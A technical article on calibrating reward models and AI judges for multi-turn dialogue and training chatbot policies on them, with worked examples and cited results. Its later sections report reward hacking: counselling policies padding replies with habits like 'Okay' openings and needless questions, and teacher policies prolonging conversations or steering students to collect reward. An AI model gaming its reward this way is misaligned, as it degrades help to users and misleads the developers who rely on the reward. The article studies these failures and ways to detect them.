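Thies and colleagues examined reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four replies. They turned scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to several items:

$$P(\text{reply } i \text{ is best})=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{r_j}}.$$

Replies with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have chances of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Well-calibrated models also tended to rank high on the benchmark. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in those last two categories because a small error can ruin an answer. They also prove that good calibration for the top choice doesn't guarantee good calibration for pairs, so their results can't replace a test of pairwise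 predictions.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, instead of producing a single score. To measure calibration on RewardBench, the researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good. The original 32-billion-parameter language model had an ECE of 26.72%. Training on preferences lowered this to 10.62%, and also labelling each reply as bad, normal or good in the training data lowered it to 5.18%.

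The final improvement makes sense, because the extra labels described what the test measured. Accuracy also rose from 81.0% to 90.9%, so the model became more accurate at assessing quality as well as better calibrated. These figures concern the quality of individual replies, not the probability that a judge prefers one to another. Like the ratings based on users' reactions, such labels set the overall level of the scores.

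None of these results shows whether a reward model is still well calibrated at turn 6. There seem to be no published calibration figures for a preference reward model at each turn of a conversation. Bai and colleagues found steady accuracy after the first turn, but accuracy doesn't measure how confident the predictions are.

#### Evidence from unfinished work

The closest evidence on reward models concerns mathematical solutions written in steps. Park and colleagues tested a reward model that scores partial solutions, and treated each score as the probability that the final answer would be right. To estimate the true probability, they had a language model complete each partial solution many times and counted the correct answers. This is like continuing a conversation several times from one reply.

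The reward model overestimated the chance of success. Across six language models, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 to 0.28 on problems similar to its training data and 0.24 to 0.51 on harder competition problems. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which language model finishes the work, but the reward model's estimates don't account for this. A dialogue reward model that predicts the result of an unfinished conversation has the same problem.

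*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains language-model agents to predict whether they will succeed at a task. In single-turn tasks, 34.1% of cases were overconfident failures and 2.7% were underconfident successes. In multi-turn tasks, underconfident successes made up 13.8% to 34.5% of cases, depending on the training method, and overconfident failures only 4% to 5%. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the number of turns may not be the cause. But the reversal is a good reason not to apply a correction fitted to single-turn data to multi-turn dialogue. If a model predicts 70% where the truth is 80%, a correction that halves the prediction's distance from 50% lowers it to 60%, which is further from the truth.

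*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured expected calibration error (ECE) at each of five turns for three chatbots, all since superseded. When GPT-5.2 built on its own earlier answers, its ECE reached 0.629 at turn 5, nearly double its baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE stayed at about 0.33 in that condition, but in a comparison condition it fell from 0.327 to 0.005 after one turn. Calibration can therefore change quickly within a conversation, and in different ways for different models. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) argues for extending calibration from single questions to conversations. Both papers concern a model's confidence in its answers or actions, so they give a reason to check a reward model at each turn but don't show how well calibrated it would be.

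### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest correction after training is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by one positive number $\tau$:

$$q=\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right).$$

If a model scores one reply 2 points above another, it predicts an 88% chance that the higher-scoring reply is preferred. Dividing that margin by a temperature of $\tau=2$ lowers the prediction to 73%. A temperature above 1 moves predictions toward 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The developer chooses the $\tau$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out votes, then tests it on conversations not used to choose it.

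The data used to fit $\tau$ should record how the judges' votes split. If a reward model always favours the majority's choice and the developer fits $\tau$ to majority labels, the loss keeps falling as $\tau$ approaches zero, and every prediction approaches 0% or 100%. Fitting $\tau$ to vote shares instead brings the predictions as close to the actual splits as a single value of $\tau$ allows.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared the two approaches on images and pairs of sentences that many people had labelled. Fitting to majority labels did worse in all nine set-ups, raising the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.134. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can adjust the probabilities in any way that preserves their order, had the same problem in all nine. The data didn't include preferences between replies, but a developer with three to five votes per comparison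 could already use vote shares instead of majorities.

#### A temperature for each part of the conversation

A reward model may be overconfident at some turns and underconfident at others, and a single temperature can't correct both. A developer can fit a separate temperature for each group of turns. Unlike ECE, the fitted temperatures also show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each group, and they don't depend on bins.

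Late groups may have too few votes for a reliable estimate. One way round this is to let the temperature change steadily with the turn number $t$:

$$\tau_t=e^{a+bt}.$$

This requires only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, for the whole conversation. If $b$ is indistinguishable from zero when the developer resamples conversations, a single temperature is safer.

Position may still explain only part of the error. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a similar method based on bins could help when a reward model overestimated nearly everything, but typically failed on the competition problems. Their correction retrained the reward model's last layer on partial solutions to 500 problems, so it could take into account the kind of problem and the position of the step. It reduced the ECE on the competition problems from 0.24–0.51 to 0.004–0.10. The lowest value was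 for a language model that solved only 0.4% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would have done about as well.

### Adjusting AI judges

The scores that an AI judge writes down aren't designed as probabilities, so they need a similar correction. Kargi and Salinas had AI judges grade two chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on six criteria and averaged the differences. They then turned the average difference $s$ into a probability:

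$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\beta s).$$

They chose $\beta$ to fit human votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, leaving out ties. The judge and the human agreed 53% of the time when the judge gave almost equal scores, and 85% of the time when its scores differed by more than 4 points. For the judge Qwen3-32B, the best $\beta$ was 0.50, and using it instead of 1 reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. A 2-point difference means a 73% chance of winning with $\beta = 0.50$, compared with 88% with $\beta = 1$.

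Kargi and Salinas used the corrected probabilities to rate 55 chatbots on the Elo scale, which expresses expected win rates as rating differences. The average error was 17.9 points, compared with 45.9 points when they used only wins, losses and ties. For two equally good chatbots, an error of 17.9 points means predicting a win rate of 53% instead of 50%, and an error of 45.9 points means predicting 57%. Both methods ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order.

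They fitted a single $\beta$ for each judge to all kinds of vote together, so the correction may be wrong for late turns even if it is right on average. They warn that the error margins on their ratings may not hold for every subgroup and recommend repeating the calibration when the prompts change.

#### Matching the whole spread of ratings

Lyu and colleagues tried to reproduce how human ratings of the same item are distributed. Their method leaves the AI judge's own parameters alone and adds a small correction to its internal calculations. A trained component chooses the correction for each text. For ordered ratings, they trained it with the ranked probability score, another proper scoring rule:

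$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(F(k)-\mathbf 1[y\le k]\big)^2.$$

Here $F(k)$ is the predicted probability of a rating of $k$ or lower, $y$ is the actual rating, and $K$ is the highest rating. Suppose a person gives a 3 on a scale from 1 to 3. A forecast of 50% for 3 and 50% for 2 scores 0.25, while a forecast of 50% for 3 and 50% for 1 scores 0.50. Lower is better, so the first forecast is better, because 2 is closer to the actual rating than 1 is. The log and Brier scores would be the same for both forecasts.

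The table shows the distance between the distributions of predicted and human ratings for the judge Qwen2.5-7B. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. One column shows the average over 14 tests, and the other shows the distance for overall reply quality in Topical-Chat, a conversation dataset.

| Correction | All 14 tests | Dialogue replies |
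|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.594 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to human ratings | 0.476 | 0.499 |
| Dirichlet calibration, which can favour particular ratings | 0.377 | 0.473 |
| Correction chosen for each text | 0.352 | 0.440 |

Averaged over all the tests, most of the improvement over temperature scaling came from letting the correction favour particular ratings, which is useful if a judge gives too many 5s. Reading the text brought a smaller gain, but it also raised the judge's average correlation with people's mean ratings from 0.449 to 0.579, so it improved the ranking as well as the probabilities. However, the correction made some accurate predictions worse and transferred poorly between tasks. A developer who trained it on opening replies would need to test it separately on late ones.

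### When a correction leaves the ranking unchanged

Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong preference, because dividing all margins by the same positive number never changes which reply wins. With a separate temperature for each stage, the model that always gives the short reply a 60% chance of being preferred can have its early prediction raised to the correct 90%. At late turns the correct figure is 30%, but raising the temperature can only bring the prediction down towards 50%. The Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.17, but at any finite temperature the short reply still has the higher score, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring reply would choose it at every turn.

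Correcting the margins at one turn can change the predicted winner of the whole conversation, even when the predicted winner of each turn stays the same. Suppose a reward model predicts the three margins in the refund example, 1.39, 0.41 and −2.20, and an audit finds that its margins at turn 3 are twice as large as they should be. Halving the last margin changes the sum from −0.41 to 0.69 and raises A's predicted chance of winning the conversation from 40% to 67%. A temperature $\tau$ for a group of turns works like a turn weight of $1/\tau$, so the developer should also test the temperature against judgements of whole conversations.

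| Correction | Ranking of replies to the same message | Ranking of conversations by summed margins |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all turns | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A temperature for each group of turns | Unchanged | Can change |
| Isotonic regression | Unchanged, apart from new ties | Can change |
| A correction that depends on the text | Can change | Can change |
| Retraining on soft labels | Can change | Can change |

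A correction can be valuable even when the ranking stays the same. Park and colleagues used predicted success to decide how many solutions a language model should attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.5$, seven attempts are enough for a 99% chance of at least one success. If the true probability is 0.1, seven attempts succeed only 52% of the time, and the model needs 44. In one test, the uncorrected reward model overestimated the chance of success so much that the system made about one attempt of a possible 64 and solved 23% of the problems. With corrected probabilities, it made about 41 attempts and solved 46%, compared with 48% when it always made all 64. A chatbot that passes a conversation to a human when predicted satisfaction falls below some level would depend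 on calibration in the same way.

If an audit finds that the reward model scores the wrong response higher at late turns, the developer needs to change what the model has learned. The first step is to check whether the model receives and uses the dialogue history. If it does, the next step is to collect more comparisons from those turns and retrain. Any correction fitted to the old model's margins then has to be refitted.

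## Training a dialogue model on the reward

Once the reward model is ready, it scores what the policy writes, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes $G$ replies to the same history. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}r_g.$$

If four replies score 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely. A history bonus has no effect here, because it raises all four scores equally.

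Errors that favour some replies over others do affect training. Suppose the reward model gives half a point too much to any reply that asks two questions at once. If such replies are rare in the test data, the error barely lowers the model's accuracy. But if one of eight otherwise equal replies asks two questions during training, its advantage is 0.44 and the others get −0.06. Two-question replies become more common in the next batch, and this can continue until they make up most of the policy's replies.

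### What to maximise

The developer can train the policy on the score of its next reply, on the mean or sum of its scores over a conversation, or on an estimate of how the conversation will turn out. To see how these targets differ, suppose that in the earlier clarifying-question example, answering at once scores 0.7 and asking a question scores 0.4. The answer that follows the question scores 0.9 if the chatbot makes good use of the user's response and 0.7 if it doesn't. The estimates of how the conversation will turn out are the success rates given earlier.

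| What the chatbot does | Next reply's score | Mean | Sum | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Asks a useful question, then answers | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| Asks a pointless question, then answers | 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.40 |

The next reply's score and the mean are both higher for answering at once, even when a question would help. The sum is higher for asking, even when the question is pointless. Only the expected result identifies the useful question, and a small penalty for each turn would rule out the pointless one.

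The next reply's score is a better target if the judges had already considered what would follow, as Knox and colleagues suggest they often do. The mean has an advantage over the last reply's score alone. *SOPO* (2026), in which a model works on a task over several turns with hints from a teacher, points out that a policy rewarded only at the end could write an empty first answer just to get the hints. With the mean, that empty answer would lower the reward. But a conversation that scores 0.6 and then 0.7 has the same mean as one that scores 0.65 in a single turn, so *SOPO* adds a separate penalty for the longer one.

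### Estimating how the conversation will end

#### By simulating it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate a reply's value by continuing the conversation with a simulated user. Their multiturn-aware reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\text{MR}(h_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[R^{*}(\text{whole conversation})\mid h_t,y_t\big].$$

This is the action value again. The conversation score $R^{*}$ is task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the chatbot was, minus a length penalty. To limit computation, each simulation runs for at most $w$ further turns.

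In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code straight away, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns, the multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question.

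Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant over at least eight turns. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the trained one rose. This evidence is useful because the users were real, but the study didn't include a model trained on immediate rewards, so the evidence that looking ahead beats immediate rewards comes only from simulated users.

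The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate test, it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, although it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

#### By learning it from past conversations

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, avoid simulating users during training. Their method, IterPO, turns the multi-turn problem into a series of single-turn ones:

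1. Deploy the current policy $\pi$ and record complete conversations with their results.
2. Label every reply with the rewards that followed it, reduced by a factor $\gamma$ for each turn of delay.
3. Train a reward model to predict this label from the history and the reply. The model now estimates the action value $Q^{\pi}(h,y)$.
4. Take histories from the recorded conversations, have the policy write several new replies to each, and train it with ordinary single-turn GRPO on the predicted values.
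5. Deploy the new policy and start again, because the old estimates describe how the old policy would have continued.

Suppose a negotiation ends after three replies with a reward of 0.8, and $\gamma=0.9$. Discounting that reward back from the last reply gives the three replies labels of 0.648, 0.72 and 0.8, so nobody has to decide how much each one contributed.

The method relies on a classic result about policy improvement. Suppose that, at every history, the new policy's replies have an average $Q^{\pi}$ at least as high as the old policy's. Then using the new policy for the first reply and the old one for the rest can't lower the expected result. Using the new policy for the second reply as well can't lower it either, and so on to the end of the conversation.

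Errors in the estimates weaken this guarantee. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and training finds the best policy for those estimates, then

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}\ge-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, errors of 0.01 could make the new policy worse by as much as 0.2. But an error that is the same for every reply to a history does no harm, just like a history bonus.

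Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six kinds of negotiation between two copies of a small language model, training only one of the copies. They ran four rounds of 400 conversations. The table shows the average discounted result in new scenarios. The next-turn method is the same except that it ignores everything after the current turn.

| Negotiation | Before training | Next turn only | IterPO |
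|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with five disputed issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Each method had only three training runs. Looking ahead has a clear lead over next-turn training for the five-issue project and a borderline one for the books, hats and balls, and the other differences could be chance. Looking ahead seems to help most when the parties can trade one issue for another, which takes several turns to work out. For the camping supplies, a different method, trained only on whether a deal was reached, did best, at 0.54.

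The IterPO policies reached agreement in fewer turns, and their deals also improved when measured without the discount. The discount encourages speed, since a deal worth 0.72 now counts as much as one worth 0.8 a turn later. Favoring speed may suit a negotiation better than a conversation with someone in distress. The method also needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds and whose replies vary enough for the reward model to learn which ones work.

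### How policies exploit a conversation's average score

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as a counsellor, using a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They wanted to know whether training on several turns would prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better replies. This seemed possible because the policy had learned to start most of its replies with "Okay" in single-turn training, and a reward model given the conversation history might penalise the repetition.

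In the multi-turn experiment, the policy continued a conversation from a dataset, writing up to four replies while another language model played the patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward was the mean of these scores. Every reply in a conversation received the same advantage. For example, if the scores were 2, 2, 2 and 0 and the group's average reward was 1, the advantage would be 0.5, and training would make even the poor last reply more likely.

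Some runs also used penalties that changed as training went on. Every few steps, a language model read a sample of replies with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could add one new habit at a time to a list. A second model checked every reply against the list, which gives the reward

$$R(C)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(h_t,y_t)-\lambda\,n(C).$$

Here $n(C)$ is the number of different listed habits in the conversation, and $\lambda$ is the size of each penalty, 0.5 in the main experiments. The formula penalises each habit once per conversation, even if it appears in all four replies.

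Seeing several turns did not prevent the hacking. The reward kept rising, while scores on MindEval, a separate test of simulated counselling conversations, rose and then fell. With penalties, the MindEval scores stayed high. By step 195 the list had 13 habits, several of them familiar from single-turn training. They included asking two or more questions at once, offering a menu of options, praising ordinary remarks and repeating the patient's story before getting to the point.

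Baldo and colleagues show the multi-turn scores only as curves, but they give numbers for the similar single-turn runs. MindEval scores range from 1 to 6.

| Single-turn training | Best MindEval score | Average, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

The reward model gave the worse counsellor the higher score. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The average reply showed more than four of the listed habits without penalties and fewer than two with them.

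The same language model proposed the penalties and judged the MindEval conversations, so its scores could have favoured the penalised policy. But the gaps were at least as large with two other judges. The patients and judges were all language models, so the experiment doesn't show how real patients would react.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that penalised the habits they had found. Its accuracy hardly changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and the policy then exploited it mostly through new habits. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI judge, where the policy learned to write very long replies, ask needless questions and repeat recent turns word for word. A reward based on length led to other tricks.

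### Rewarding progress instead of the current level

A reward at every turn can also encourage a chatbot to keep talking. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot teacher to find out whether a simulated student preferred stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a language model read the conversation and estimated the probability $p_t$ of the student's true preference. The teacher's extra reward was either $p_t - 0.5$, where 0.5 is the probability for a blind guess, or the change in $p_t$ since the previous turn.

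Suppose the probability starts at 0.5 and then goes to 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

| Turn | Probability | Reward for the level | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 0.4 |

After turn 2 the teacher learns nothing more about the student, but the reward for the level still pays 0.4 a turn. The reward for the change pays nothing, because the intermediate values cancel:

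$$(p_1-p_0)+(p_2-p_1)+\dots+(p_T-p_{T-1})=p_T-p_0.$$

The total reward is the last probability minus the first, however many turns the conversation has. The policy also can't gain reward by lowering the probability and raising it again, provided that falls count as negative rewards. If the developer rewarded rises and ignored falls, a path from 0.5 to 0.8, down to 0.4 and back to 0.8 would receive 0.7 instead of 0.3.

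The experiment supported this. As training went on, teachers rewarded for the level had longer conversations, and fewer conversations finished within the turn limit. Teachers rewarded for changes in the logarithm of the probability, which cancel in the same way, did not prolong their conversations. An AI judge comparing the quality of the conversations preferred those of the teachers rewarded for changes 81% of the time.

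Rewarding teachers for changes in the plain probability instead of its level removed the incentive to keep talking, but it didn't improve the conversations. These teachers won only 40% of quality comparisons against teachers with no extra reward, about the same as teachers rewarded for the level.

Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewarding changes in a quantity leaves the best policy the same. This is the credit-assignment rule that credit can move between turns, and it requires the quantity to be zero after the conversation ends. Here the total reward includes the final value, $p_T$, so it also favours ending with a good guess about the student. This was desirable in the experiment, but a developer who wants only to speed up learning should subtract $p_T$ at the end.

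The quantity being rewarded matters as much as how the rewards are added up. Another version rewarded the teacher when the language model made a confident prediction of the student's preference, whether or not the prediction was right. This teacher steered all students towards hands-on activities. It adapted better than the teacher with no extra reward in 96% of comparisons for students who preferred such activities, but in only 0.5% for students who preferred stories.

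### Do better probabilities produce better policies?

Improving a reward model's calibration may have no effect on the policy. For the four replies with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 halves the advantages, so the policy learns more slowly and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has relatively more influence. Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which cancels the correction.

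A separate temperature for each part of the conversation matters if the target is the mean or sum, because it works like a turn weight. *DDO-RM* (2026) makes the general point that methods that use the size of the scores are more sensitive to poor calibration than those that use only their order.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model that gives nearly equal scores to the policy's likely replies can train the policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so it doubles when the variance is eight times smaller. A well-calibrated model will give similar scores when judges are divided, and slow learning is then reasonable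 because people don't agree on what the policy should learn.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Policies did significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different language model from the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts.

Evidence from conversation data suggests that calibration does matter. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for differences in how individual raters use the scale, without changing which reply wins any comparison. In a test on PRISM, the policy trained on uncorrected scores collapsed after moving a certain distance from the starting model, while the one trained on corrected scores did not. This was a single test with one policy and one reward model.

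#### Evidence from mathematics

In a more detailed experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*) trained a small language model to solve mathematical problems and changed only the reward. One reward came from a judge that was a language model they had converted to output probabilities. Another came from a judge that used the same underlying model but read the probability from its ordinary next-word predictions. Neither judge saw the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

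| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Converted judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Correct answers | 76.9% | – |

The converted judge had about half the calibration error of the other judge, but the policy trained on it was only 1.3 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Even a clear difference couldn't have been attributed to calibration alone, because the converted judge was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Both judges had received the same kind of correction after training, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of that correction.

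Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the small gain to the 57% of groups in which the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn little from either judge's scores. They expected accurate probabilities to matter more on hard problems, but there the converted judge became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. The policy trained on the converted judge's scores reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the correct answers.

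#### What a dialogue experiment would need

A test for dialogue should compare two versions of one reward model, one with a correction for each part of the conversation and one without. The correction doesn't change the ranking of replies to the same message, so any difference between the resulting policies would come from the size of the scores. Both policies should start from the same point and train on the mean or sum of rewards over several turns, and each run should be repeated several times. A run with random rewards would show how much the policy changes without useful feedback.

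Dialogue has no answer key, so people would have to judge new conversations during training to check whether the corrected probabilities stay accurate as the policy changes. After training, different people should compare complete conversations from the two policies. If the better policy wins 53% of the time, its lead over 50% reaches twice the standard error after about 1,100 independent comparisons.

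### Warning signs during training

A rising reward shows only that the policy is getting better at earning it. Several other measurements can show a developer that something is going wrong:

- An independent score stops rising or falls while the reward climbs. The score should come from people, or from a judge that played no part in training.
- One habit spreads across unrelated conversations. Counting common openings, questions per reply and repeated phrases is cheap. In a creative-writing run by Baldo and colleagues, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic".
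- Conversations or replies get longer without better results, or fewer conversations finish within the turn limit.
- First replies get worse while last replies improve, which may mean that the policy is holding back to get more help from the user.
- Predicted satisfaction moves away from what people report, at some turns or at all of them. In the mathematics experiment, the converted judge's average stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the main run, a steady error that gave no sign of hacking.
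- Nearly all the replies in a group get the same score, so the policy has stopped learning from them.

A developer who sees the independent score fall can go back to an earlier version of the policy. In the counselling experiment, this would have recovered 0.3 points on MindEval. Going back requires saving versions regularly and testing each one on conversations it carries on by itself. Testing single replies to old histories would miss habits that build up over several turns.
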